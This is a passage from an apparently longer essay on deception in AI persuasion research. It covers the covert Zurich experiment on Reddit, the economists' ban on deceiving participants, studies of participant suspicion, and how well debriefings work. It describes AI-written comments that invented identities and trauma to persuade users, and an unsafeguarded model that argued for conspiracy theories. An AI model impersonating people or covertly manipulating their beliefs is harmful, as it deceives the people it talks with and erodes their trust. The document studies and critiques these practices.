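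Secrecy made the missing posts harder to deal with. People who have consented to a study can tell researchers why they are leaving and whether their data may still be used. On Reddit, the closest thing to withdrawing was deleting a post, and the people who did so didn't know they were in a study. The researchers could still have reported how many posts each condition lost without giving up the covert design.

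### What a delta measures

A delta may mean that the poster has abandoned a view, accepted a small correction, or wants to acknowledge a good argument. The abstract includes a discussion in which a poster proposes higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. The poster awards a delta with thanks for raising factors "that I previously ignored", but doesn't say that the proposal was wrong.

Humans earn deltas on the same terms, so courtesy alone wouldn't favour the AI, but courtesy does matter when estimating how many beliefs changed. The researchers had no opinion scores from before and after, so nobody can compare their 18 per cent with a shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale. They also didn't ask posters a month later whether the change had lasted. Posters couldn't try to please a researcher they didn't know about, but they still had an audience on a forum that rewards people for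 changing their minds.

The posters also knew that people would try to persuade them, because they had asked for it and the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post. The experiment hid the study and the use of AI, but not the aim of the comments. It therefore can't show how people respond to an adviser whose aim they don't know, which is when the case for concealment is strongest. People who ask strangers for counter-arguments may also be quite unlike the people a fraudster would choose, and keeping the study secret doesn't correct for this. A covert study elsewhere could reach less willing people, but it would be harder to defend ethically.

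### Invented experiences

Many of the comments relied on invented identities and experiences. Jaidka and Ahmed used an LLM to code the comments and found that 42.9 per cent claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 64.7 per cent appealed to personal experience. About three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. The public archive doesn't label comments by experimental condition, so outsiders can't tell whether the generic AI invented fewer experiences than the personalised one.

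Real manipulators lie, so there is a reason to let a model lie in a test of dangerous capabilities. But a developer also needs to know whether the lies made the model more persuasive. Training a model not to claim human experiences could remove much of the danger if invented biographies won most of the deltas, but it would achieve little if the arguments won them. The researchers could have found out by allowing invented biographies in a random half of the comments. They could also have run this comparison with people who had agreed to hear untrue claims.

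### What secrecy added

The experiment had advantages over a typical online study. Posters chose their own topics, defended opinions they presumably held, and received no payment. But researchers can get these advantages openly by recruiting unpaid volunteers and letting them pick a topic. Secrecy was needed only to prevent posters from changing their behaviour for the researchers' benefit.

Because the experiment was secret, the researchers also couldn't ask posters whether they were adults, whether they suspected anything, or even whether they were human. Alpert and Adams note that Reddit now hosts so much AI-generated content that the experiment may partly have tested whether AI can persuade other AI. The researchers reported that no user raised the possibility that AI had written their comments, but some may have suspected it without saying so. Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts,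 although the order of events is unclear.

The bigger problem is that the experiment had no comparison group of people who knew they were taking part. At best, it measured *e*, the effect on people who don't know, using a measure that other studies don't use. It could not measure *r*, the part of the effect that people's resistance removes when they do know. The success rate on Reddit could be high whether consented studies underestimate AI persuasion, overestimate it or get it about right, so the experiment doesn't show that a covert design would change a verdict.

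### The ethics review and its aftermath

According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a University of Zurich ethics committee received the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The researchers told participants nothing beforehand and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, yet wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study. The university says responsibility lies with the researchers because the lead researcher started the experiment only after leaving the university in September 2024.

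The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April and complained to the university. By then the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but the university considered the risks minimal and thought that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

Reddit responded much more harshly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

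The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo covered the case. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced an outcome since. Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI comments, which let Jaidka and Ahmed study them.

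The backlash also left other researchers without a full paper or the data behind the success rates, so they can't settle the questions about deleted posts and the human baseline. Covert studies are especially vulnerable to this because participants have no say until the data have been collected.

### The defence and the objection

In a note to the moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had also chosen a setting where people ask for arguments against their own views. This last point is somewhat persuasive, since someone who asks for a rebuttal and gets an honest one has lost very little.

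Many of the rebuttals were not honest, though. A moderator objected that the bots had made claims such as "I am a sexual assault survivor", and that the researchers had manipulated members instead of observing them. The moderators also considered the profiling invasive. They said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. The researchers' argument about feasibility doesn't justify the impersonation. They may have needed to hide the AI, but they could have instructed it not to invent a trauma.

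The moderators pointed to OpenAI's research as an alternative because the company had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on its users. According to Alpert and Adams, OpenAI recruited testers to evaluate posts. This method allows a fair comparison between human and AI replies to the same post. But a tester who never held the poster's opinion can only judge how persuasive a reply seems, so the method doesn't measure whether replies change people's minds.

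Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the forum itself. She asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Losing that trust would also be a problem for later covert research, which needs people who don't suspect anything.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

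Facebook faced similar criticism in 2014 over a study of emotional contagion, the spread of moods between people. The company had altered the news feeds of more than 689,000 users to test how friends' positive or negative posts affected their mood. Facebook hid the study from its users but showed them real posts, whereas the accounts on r/ChangeMyView also lied about who was speaking. Facebook's defenders argued at the time that the study complied with its data policy, but the company later admitted that it had done the study the wrong way. Alpert and Adams consider the Reddit experiment worse because it was more personal and more political, and because it broke the platform's rules. Companies that own a platform can run cleaner experiments because they control what each user sees. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, note that platforms still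 routinely run large experiments without disclosing them.

### Other experiments in natural settings

Covert experiments on Reddit continued after the controversy. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, collected data there from April 2025 to January 2026, without consent and with what they call "a mild form of deception". They gave users small awards from an account that either looked human or was openly a bot. A short scripted message praised the user's logic, empathy or morals, or said that the user had won a lottery. Some users received nothing and served as a control group, which the r/ChangeMyView experiment lacked.

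The awards did not make people more active, and lottery awards from the bot seemed to make them less active, although the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also couldn't tell whether most recipients had noticed the award. So a covert study doesn't necessarily find large effects. But messages of at most 100 characters are weak evidence of what an AI can do in an argument. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested something closer to argument by replying to hateful posts on X with LLM-written messages. The replies tailored to each post did not reduce hate speech and may have made it worse.

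Debt collection lets researchers measure persuasion with real money at stake. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers. The gap shrank to about 1 point by day 30, after humans had taken over all the calls.

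The AI callers used scripts and an obviously synthetic voice, and the cases date from 2021 and 2022, so the result can't be applied to current models. The design is still useful because it had a randomised human comparison and counted actual repayments, and the borrowers knew what the caller wanted. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports the opposite result from field experiments in debt collection, where undisclosed AI collectors outperformed people by 49 to 94 per cent when the AI showed an emotion that suited the situation. Both sets of experiments were realistic, but neither result could have been predicted from the other.

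Researchers can also study persuasion in everyday settings with people who have agreed to take part. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people joined a study of how relationships form online and exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week. The researchers did not tell them that one partner was an LLM, and instructed the LLM to hide it. On the last day, each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless app. The LLM succeeded with 46 per cent of participants (about ten people) and the human partners with 18 per cent (about four). The numbers are small, and the partners recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. Still, nearly half of the participants did what the LLM asked, even though they knew they were in a study.

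## Evidence behind the economists' ban on deception

Deceiving participants can do harm that appears only after a study ends. Someone who learns that researchers lied to her may disbelieve the next instructions she reads, even if a different team wrote them and they are true. Experimental economists ban deception mainly for this reason. They see participants' trust in instructions as a resource that all researchers share, and they believe each deception depletes it. People who defend hidden persuasion tests assume that the knowledge gained outweighs such harms, so the size of those harms matters.

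### The ban and its reasoning

Economists usually trace the ban to Sidney Siegel, a statistician and psychologist active in the 1950s and 1960s. In the following decades, Vernon Smith and Charles Plott did the most to make it a norm of experimental economics. The field's leading journal, *Experimental Economics*, does not consider studies that use deception. Elsewhere the ban is less strict. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (Hersch, 2015) cites a survey of economists in which 60 per cent had reviewed a paper they thought deceptive. Only a third of those reviewers said they would always recommend rejecting such a paper.

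Economists ban deception mainly because their experiments depend on participants believing what they are told. Wilson (2014), in *The meaning of deceive in experimental economic science*, denies that the ban comes from "any deontic aversion to dishonesty", meaning a belief that lying is wrong in itself. Economists pay participants according to their choices and use those choices to work out what people want. As *The Method of Experimental Economics* (2005) explains, the theories under test assume that people understand and believe the link between what they do and what they earn. Suppose a participant can give part of $20 to a stranger in the next room, and she keeps it all. She looks selfish, but she may doubt that there is a stranger. Persuasion tests that use bonus money have the same problem, since someone who doubts that the researchers will invest her dollar isn't really making an investment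 decision.

Trust is hard to protect because many researchers recruit from the same subject pool. Ortmann and Hertwig (2002), in *The Costs of Deception*, call participants' expectation of honesty a common good. A researcher who deceives participants gets all the benefit of the finding, but the resulting distrust affects everyone who later recruits them. Each researcher therefore has an incentive to deceive more often than is good for researchers as a group, and a ban removes that incentive.

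The economist John Hey gave the usual account of the ban, which counts telling participants "the wrong things" as deception but allows economists to withhold information.

Hersch argues that the shared-pool argument doesn't support this line between lies and omissions, because participants who discover a misleading omission could lose as much trust in researchers as those who discover a lie. One team of economists, for example, sorted participants into groups by how cooperative they had been and didn't tell them the matching wasn't random. Ortmann and Hertwig partly agree. They say people fill gaps in what they're told with default assumptions, such as that everyone else in the room is also a participant, so an omission can mislead them when one of those assumptions is false.

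The objection applies to AI persuasion tests in which researchers don't disclose the AI's aim. Many people would assume that a chatbot supplied by researchers is neutral. They may feel tricked if they learn it wasn't, even though nobody said anything false. A notice that some details are missing, like the one in the consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master*, makes that reaction less likely because participants no longer have reason to think they know everything.

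### The Berkeley experiment

Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, tested whether deception makes people less trusting by deceiving some participants and then inviting them back. They told these participants that a computer partner was human, a lie that a persuasion researcher might also tell.

The 261 participants, mostly students at the University of California, Berkeley, played a trust game. One player received $20 and decided how much to send to a partner. The researchers tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to return. In half of the sessions, 132 people played with each other. In the other half, 129 people thought they were playing with each other but played with a program that imitated earlier human players. The researchers told these participants about the deception while they waited for their cheques.

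Two to three weeks later, all 261 people received an invitation to another experiment, with a different researcher's name on it and an extra $10 for taking part. The 142 who came back divided $20 between themselves and an anonymous partner (the dictator game), made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Jamison and colleagues expected the deceived participants to suspect that their new partners were computers too, and so to give and cooperate less. They expected no difference in the lottery choices, which didn't involve a partner.

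| Outcome | Not deceived | Deceived | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned: everyone | 58% | 51% | No | No |
| Returned: women | 66% | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| Returned: men | 48% | 65% | Only at the 10% level | No |
| Average amount kept in the dictator game | $14.58 | $14.92 | No | No |
| Defected in the prisoner's dilemma | 65% | 68% | No | No |
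| Made inconsistent lottery choices | 2.6% | 13.8% | Yes | No |

The correction is needed because researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance. Jamison and colleagues used the Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. They warn that it may be too strict here because their outcomes were related to each other. After the correction, the drop among women was the only significant difference in return rates. In the later tasks, the only result that remained significant was that deceived women made more inconsistent lottery choices, and only at the looser 10 per cent level.

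The lottery result is weaker evidence against deception than it looks. The riskier lottery became steadily more attractive over the ten choices, so a consistent person would switch to it once and stay there. Nine of the 65 deceived participants switched back and forth, compared with two of the other 77. Jamison and colleagues suggest that deceived people had stopped taking the research seriously, which is plausible, but a few careless answers would produce the same pattern.

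The change in who returned is the stronger result. By the second round, women made up 65 per cent of the undeceived group but 52 per cent of the deceived group. If a laboratory lost women in this way, its results could change in experiments where men and women behave differently, even if no participant had become more suspicious.

Contrary to the researchers' main prediction, earlier deception made no significant difference to how people treated a partner. But with only 142 people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points in cooperation. The people most offended by the lie may also have stayed away. When Jamison and colleagues discussed the results with psychologists and economists, each group thought the data supported what it already believed.

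### Later studies of suspicion

Later researchers mostly found that deception makes people more suspicious without changing what they do. In *Much Ado About Deception*, Barrera and Simpson (2012) ran one experiment on people who had been deceived and another on people who had only indirect exposure to deception. Deception affected what participants believed about researchers' methods but had no significant effect on the validity of later results.

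Krawczyk (2015), in *Trust me, I am an economist*, tried to make participants more trusting by telling some of them that the experiment would involve no deception. Telling them during recruitment made no difference. When the instructions included reminders, participants reported much less suspicion but behaved the same way in a task that depended on trust.

Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online pools, without deceiving any of them. According to a summary by the Psychonomic Society, people who had been deceived in the past were no more likely to be suspicious, and suspicious people made much the same choices as trusting ones in games about dividing money. The researchers' analysis favoured no effect of suspicion over some effect by more than 30 to 1. However, the study was correlational and relied on people to remember past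 deceptions and admit their suspicions.

The largest experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do short tasks for pay. Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022), in *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, paid 927 people according to the coin flips they reported and 1,209 people according to a die roll they reported. Nobody checked the results, so participants could earn more by lying. The researchers told some participants the study's true purpose, gave others an incomplete account, and gave a third group a false one. In the second experiment, they told a fourth group that the study was about "Juggling Clowns", to make them suspect a lie.

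The absurd story did make people more suspicious, but neither it nor the ordinary false purpose had a robust effect on honesty. Past experience of deception had no effect either. Rahwan and colleagues also describe a replication of the Berkeley experiment in which only 8 per cent of participants dropped out between the two rounds. It found no differences in behaviour, so the Berkeley result on lotteries may have been a fluke or a product of who came back. (This replication seems to be the work of Barrera and Simpson, so it shouldn't count as a separate result.)

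These findings are good evidence that one deception doesn't ruin a participant for every later study, but they are weaker evidence about persuasion. In the coin and die tasks, a false report earned a participant the same money whatever she thought the study was about, so suspicion gave her little reason to act differently. Suspicion could matter much more in a persuasion test, because a person who thinks the researchers are hiding something may also start to doubt the chatbot.

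### Suspicion and social influence

The research closest to persuasion is older and concerns conformity. In a typical experiment, a participant judges the length of lines after several other people have given an obviously wrong answer. The others are confederates, actors who work for the researcher, and the experiment tests whether the participant goes along with them. Ortmann and Hertwig found 14 studies that compared suspicious participants with unsuspicious ones. In ten of them, suspicious participants conformed less, and the difference was medium to large where the reviewers could calculate it. The other four studies found no significant difference.

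If the same applied to AI, suspicion would make a chatbot look less persuasive than it is. But these studies can't show that suspicion caused the resistance. Independent-minded people may be more likely both to doubt a cover story and to stick to their own answer. Most researchers also asked about suspicion only after the task, when participants who had resisted could easily say they had seen through the cover story.

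Participants also hide what they know about a study. In experiments from 1973, a confederate told people about the study in advance, and the researcher later asked them whether they had heard anything. Between about 30 and 80 per cent of them lied, depending on the condition. If participants in AI studies do the same, asking them at the end whether they suspected deception will miss many who did.

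Suspicion seems to have spread as psychologists deceived more people. In the leading social psychology journal, the share of studies that used deception rose from 16 per cent in 1961 to 47 per cent in 1971. Until the mid-1960s, about one in ten participants in conformity experiments reported suspicion, but between 1967 and 1973 the figure was 40 to 60 per cent. The shared-pool argument predicts such a rise, although part of it could be because researchers asked better questions about suspicion.

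It is less clear how suspicion spreads. Ortmann and Hertwig found that people who had been through a deceptive experiment sometimes behaved differently in later experiments, especially similar ones. They found little evidence that hearing about deception second-hand has the same effect. The most striking case is an anecdote from the 1980s, in which a participant had a real epileptic seizure during an experiment and three of the other five participants said they had wondered whether the researchers had staged it. Some of them had taken psychology courses where they read about famous deceptions.

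The review's findings are also encouraging for authorised deception. Participants told only that a study might involve deception generally behaved like those told nothing, whereas those given details of its true purpose behaved differently. A general notice may therefore have little effect on the results of a persuasion test. One of the researchers whose work the review covers suggested a less reassuring explanation, that the notice only confirms what participants already suspected.

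### What economists and participants object to

In 2018, 788 experimental economists responded to a worldwide survey about practices that might count as deception. In March 2020, 445 students from the subject pools of three university economics laboratories, in Santa Barbara, Tucson and Nottingham, answered a similar one. Both groups rated how deceptive each practice was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The table gives the average ratings for five of the seven practices.

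| Practice | Economists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Using confederates or bots without saying so | 5.33 | 4.20 |
| Relying on participants to misunderstand the instructions | 4.78 | 4.30 |
| Announcing ten rounds, then surprising people with ten more | 3.88 | 4.18 |
| Running a field experiment on people who don't know they are in one | 3.23 | 4.53 |
| Using people's answers in a way they weren't told about | 3.18 | 3.72 |

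Economists rated undisclosed bots as the most deceptive practice and covert field experiments as one of the least, whereas students rated the covert experiment as the most deceptive. Students also reacted more negatively to it than to the bots, even though their question about bots said that participants would think they were dealing with another person. This may be partly because the covert experiment described to students asked people for unpaid effort.

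The difference matters for AI persuasion because a study can use an undisclosed chatbot, a covert design or both, as the Reddit experiment did. Economists' norms are strictest about the undisclosed chatbot, but if students' views are a guide, participants would mind the covert design more. The economists' rule protects researchers' shared interest in trust, which is different from protecting participants, so a developer that adopted it would still need a separate reason to avoid covert studies.

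The students' other answers are a problem for supporters of the ban. All three laboratories had a no-deception policy, but 73 per cent of students didn't know about it, and only 21 per cent thought that their laboratory never deceived people. Most participants therefore can't have been relying on the laboratory's reputation for honesty. The ban could still work in a simpler way, since people who take part only in honest experiments don't learn to be suspicious by being deceived.

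Three-quarters of the students said they would take part at least as often as before after learning that a laboratory had deceived them. This roughly matches the small overall drop at Berkeley. The figure probably overstates participants' tolerance, because students annoyed by earlier research were less likely to answer a laboratory's email.

### Online panels

A university laboratory can keep its promise to participants. Berkeley's had two lists of participants, one of them deception-free, and when researchers got permission to deceive people from that list, the laboratory moved those people to the other one. AI developers and many psychologists recruit from online panels, where thousands of researchers with different rules share the same workers. An economist who never deceives participants may therefore recruit people whom a psychologist has recently deceived.

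The shared-pool argument is in one way weaker for online workers, because many of them have already been deceived in studies. Only 11 per cent of the MTurk workers in the second experiment by Rahwan and colleagues said that they had never experienced deception in a study, and the most common answer was four different kinds. One more false purpose will hardly change what such people expect. Most of the workers (78 per cent) also thought that researchers should be allowed to give a false purpose on MTurk. When paid to predict other workers' views accurately, however, participants guessed on average that only 54 per cent would agree.

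The argument is stronger in another way, because panel workers stay in the pool longer than students do. Psychology departments have traditionally recruited from introductory courses, which bring in new students every year. Ortmann and Hertwig speculate that departments do this partly to avoid people who have learned to be suspicious. The MTurk workers who had experienced deception had been on the site for almost three years on average. A researcher can exclude people from her own earlier studies, but she usually can't find out what other researchers told them.

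Deceiving people in AI persuasion tests may mainly harm other AI persuasion tests. If deception affects later behaviour mostly in similar studies, a person who learns that an investment chatbot had a covert goal may well distrust the next chatbot, though she won't necessarily distrust a memory test. MTurk workers who had experienced deception more often reported changing their behaviour in similar tasks than in different ones. However, Rahwan and colleagues point out that experiments on similar tasks have mostly found no such effect.

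Even a modest effect could mislead a developer that tests every new model on the same panel. In a hypothetical example, an older model shifts opinions by 12 points among people new to such tests. Its successor has a true effect of 14 points, but a third of its participants remember an earlier debriefing and respond only half as strongly. The measured effect is then about 11.7 points, so the developer would conclude that the new model is no more persuasive than the old one. The developer could avoid this mistake by retesting both models at the same time and randomly assigning participants to them.

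The MTurk experiments measured honesty on a single platform. They did not measure how suspicious people are on other panels, such as Prolific, or how suspicion affects a conversation with an AI. A developer could collect this evidence cheaply by asking participants what earlier studies had told them and checking whether those who had encountered a deceptive chatbot were harder to persuade.

### Cooper's four conditions

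Some economists think the ban should have exceptions. In 2014, the economist David Cooper wrote that only an extremist would rule out deception in every case, and he proposed four conditions that might together make it acceptable.

1. The deception does no more harm to participants than an ordinary economics experiment without deception.
2. The study would be prohibitively difficult without it.
3. The researchers debrief participants adequately.
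4. The study is valuable enough to justify the costs of deceiving people.

A test of AI manipulation can meet the first condition if its fictions are harmless. Invented products are harmless if participants receive all the money they are owed. The condition is harder to meet with real political issues, because some of the change in opinion can last for at least a month, as it did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Economics experiments don't usually leave people with different political opinions. The conversation causes that change, but falsely telling people that the AI is neutral may add to it by making them less wary.

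The second condition is the most demanding, because each false statement has to meet it separately. Google DeepMind invented partners, products and pay-outs, and the usefulness of one invention doesn't make the others necessary. Economists have developed substitutes for many common deceptions, and some lies may achieve little. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies in which participants played games about money with fictitious players. Some participants knew that the other players were fictitious, while others believed that they were real.

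The lie significantly affected only one of seven measures of behaviour, the lowest offer people would accept in a bargaining game. With seven measures, one such result could easily be chance. Participants were deceived or not according to which study they were in, rather than by random assignment, so other differences between the studies may have hidden an effect. Still, a developer that wants to present a fiction as real should first check, perhaps with an inexpensive pilot study, whether people behave differently when they know it is a fiction.

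Online tests often fail the third condition because people can leave by closing a window. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* examined 157 online studies of prosocial behaviour. Of these, 42 had deceived participants, and none of the 42 appeared to have a way to debrief people who dropped out. This is a particular problem for persuasion tests, since someone who leaves after the chat has heard the AI's whole case but never learns that it had a covert goal. A compulsory quiz at the end doesn't reach people who have already left. Researchers could use the recruitment platform to message everyone who started the study, but they can't make people read the message. Even participants who finish may pay little attention. In the second MTurk experiment, those who had experienced deception before spent an average of 13 seconds on the debriefing page, and the others spent 8.

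The case for deception in dangerous-capability evaluations is strongest on the fourth condition. A test that could stop the release of a highly manipulative model is worth more than another estimate of an average effect, and the evidence suggests that a single deception does limited damage to the subject pool. But if an honest version of the test would put the model on the same side of the threshold, the deception adds nothing to the decision and doesn't justify even a small harm.

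## What debriefing can and cannot undo

Cooper would allow deception only with an adequate debriefing, and psychologists rely on debriefing even more. If the debriefing doesn't work, people leave a persuasion test with whatever beliefs the AI gave them.

### The rules and whom they bind

The dispute over deception in psychology goes back to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which participants thought they were giving another person electric shocks. Dalhousie University's *Research Ethics* still uses Milgram's question as its example of a question difficult or impossible to answer without deception.

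Psychologists in the US follow the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Standard 8.07 allows deception under four conditions.

- The study's likely scientific, educational or applied value is significant enough to justify it.
- No effective method without deception is feasible.
- The psychologists don't reasonably expect the research to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
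- They explain the deception as early as they can, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

Standard 8.08, on debriefing, requires psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the study and take "reasonable steps" to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. If psychologists learn that the research has harmed someone, they must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm. A researcher can meet this standard without checking whether the correction worked.

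The code binds APA members, and bodies such as state licensing boards can also adopt and enforce it. It doesn't bind a computer scientist who runs a persuasion test at an AI company, although it may bind a psychologist on the same team. The APA's draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) would require psychologists who work outside an institution or funding agency to match the standards of comparable studies that an ethics board has approved. The draft is narrower than the current code in one respect, because it asks psychologists to correct misconceptions that participants "express about the research". That wouldn't cover a new opinion on immigration that a participant took home from the study. The revision was still a draft in August 2026, when the APA scheduled a session on it in *Ethics Committee Presents*.

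The Common Rule is the US government's rule for research with human participants. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an ethics board may let researchers change or omit parts of informed consent if four conditions are met.

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The change won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
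- They will give participants additional relevant information afterwards, "whenever appropriate".

The current version, under *General requirements for informed consent* (2019), keeps these four terms and adds one about identifiable data. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* treats the last of the four as calling for a complete debriefing. But the rule only requires information, and participants can receive it without returning to their earlier views.

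Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. It generally doesn't cover a private company that pays for its own persuasion test, unless the company works with a university whose ethics board reviews the study. The rule did not require Google DeepMind's ethics committee.

### Beliefs that outlast a correction

Researchers can reveal a deception in a debriefing, but its effects will remain unless participants also revise the beliefs it led them to form. A woman who learns that an investment chatbot had instructions to push a risky fund may still think that cautious investors are fools.

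*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) provides the classic evidence for this gap. It reports two experiments with 60 school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers gave them false feedback about how well they had done. The researchers then explained that they had chosen the scores at random. Participants who had been told they did well still had a higher opinion of their ability at the task than those who had been told they did badly. Observers also kept their false impressions.

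Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller version, which they called process debriefing. They told participants that first impressions can outlast the evidence for them, and discussed how this happens. This generally removed participants' mistaken views of their own ability.

False beliefs survive partly because people come up with their own explanations for them. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave participants two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some participants also wrote an explanation of why this might be so. Participants still believed in the relationship after the researchers revealed that they had invented the cases, and the results suggest that explaining it helped the belief persist. Conversations with an AI invite this sort of explaining because participants answer in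 their own words.

Distress can also outlast a debriefing. *Debriefed but still troubled?* (Miketta and Friese, 2019) reports six studies in which people received false feedback about their intelligence, or about how attractive and likeable they were. People who got negative feedback still felt worse after the researchers had told them, in writing or in person, that it was false. Every form of debriefing helped at least a little, and a long personal one helped most, but some of the bad feeling lasted two weeks or more. A chatbot that appeals to guilt or fear could cause similar lasting distress, and researchers testing ten thousand people online can't give each of them a long personal debriefing.

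### Corrections that name the falsehood

Later experiments give a clearer idea of what makes a debriefing work. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed students a short video of a theft, then misled some of them with questions implying that the thief had taken a camera (it was a wallet) and that a woman's jacket was red (it was grey). Their second study, with 439 students, compared three endings. Some students got no debriefing, some got a typical one disclosing that the study had contained misinformation, and the rest got an enhanced one that explained how memory errors happen and identified the camera detail, but not the jacket detail, as false.

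The table shows what share of the misled students who initially accepted the false detail still accepted it about eight days later.

| Debriefing | Still said "camera" | Still said "red jacket" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 77% |
| Typical | 65% | 78% |
| Enhanced, naming only the camera | 18% | 74% |

The groups behind these percentages were small, but the drop to 18 per cent is too large to ignore. The same students read the same explanation of memory errors, and it did almost nothing to correct their belief about the jacket. This result is less encouraging than that of the 1975 process debriefing. A general lesson about how people are misled may not correct a belief that the researchers never mention.

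Political claims are harder to correct. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, tested the brief debriefing statements that most university ethics boards require. They repeated two earlier misinformation studies with 1,827 people and debriefed some of them before asking for their views. False claims about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points when the debriefing came after the questions, and by 8.4 points when it came before. Debriefing therefore left part of the effect in place, but how much it removed is uncertain because the 5.9-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points. Similar statements worked more reliably on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

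Clayton and colleagues then designed a stronger debriefing. Participants read a detailed fact-check and had to click "I affirm" next to a statement that they knew they had been exposed to false information for the research. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard statement had no discernible effect. The result is impressive, but a person who has just affirmed that there is no evidence for a claim may find it awkward to endorse the claim on the next screen, even if she still believes it. The researchers want later studies to test whether the change is sincere and whether it lasts.

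In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) did measure beliefs a week after debriefing. In May 2020 they showed readers of an Irish news site two invented stories about COVID-19, mixed in with true ones. In the debriefing, they showed each invented story again, said they had made it up, and gave accurate information on the subject. Among the 1,547 people who answered the second survey a week later, the average rating of how true the invented stories were, on a scale from 0 to 100, had fallen from 29 to 19. They rated two new invented stories at 22, so they believed the corrected stories slightly less than ones they had never seen.

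One of the four false stories linked the developers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a company notorious for misusing Facebook data. Even after a second debriefing, 22 per cent of participants said they believed it, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the other three. It had also been the most widely believed at the start. If this pattern holds generally, debriefings will tend to fail on the falsehoods that people found most convincing.

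Other follow-ups by memory researchers are encouraging. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers led people to believe in childhood events that had never happened. Before the debriefing, 52 per cent believed in the event, compared with 7 per cent immediately after it and 8 per cent three days later. In *Fool me twice*, Murphy and colleagues (2020) went back to 630 people six months after a study of fake political news in which they had been debriefed. These people were less likely than new recruits to "remember" the false story they had seen, and less likely to fall for a new one.

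This protective effect is good for participants, but it can complicate a developer's later research. If a debriefing makes people more sceptical of later falsehoods, it also makes them less typical participants in the next persuasion test.

### Reversing what an AI has argued

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier whose consent form warned of inaccurate information. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it, usually for five to ten minutes.

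The correction for people who had heard the case for the theory had two stages. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the persuader's instructions, talked with them and rebutted the false claims one by one.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by an average of 13.6 points out of 100. The correction then lowered it by 19.2, leaving people about 6 points below where they started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4. The correction more than reversed the average effect in both cases, a much better result than Clayton and colleagues got from standard written debriefings.

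Participants gave their final rating in the same session, though, minutes after affirming that they had probably heard false claims, and they could easily tell which answer the researchers would welcome. One participant in the second experiment had named the theory that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour. Their confidence in it rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second. Someone whose confidence moves that far in one sitting may not hold any of the three views very firmly, and their last rating is a poor guide to what they will think next month.

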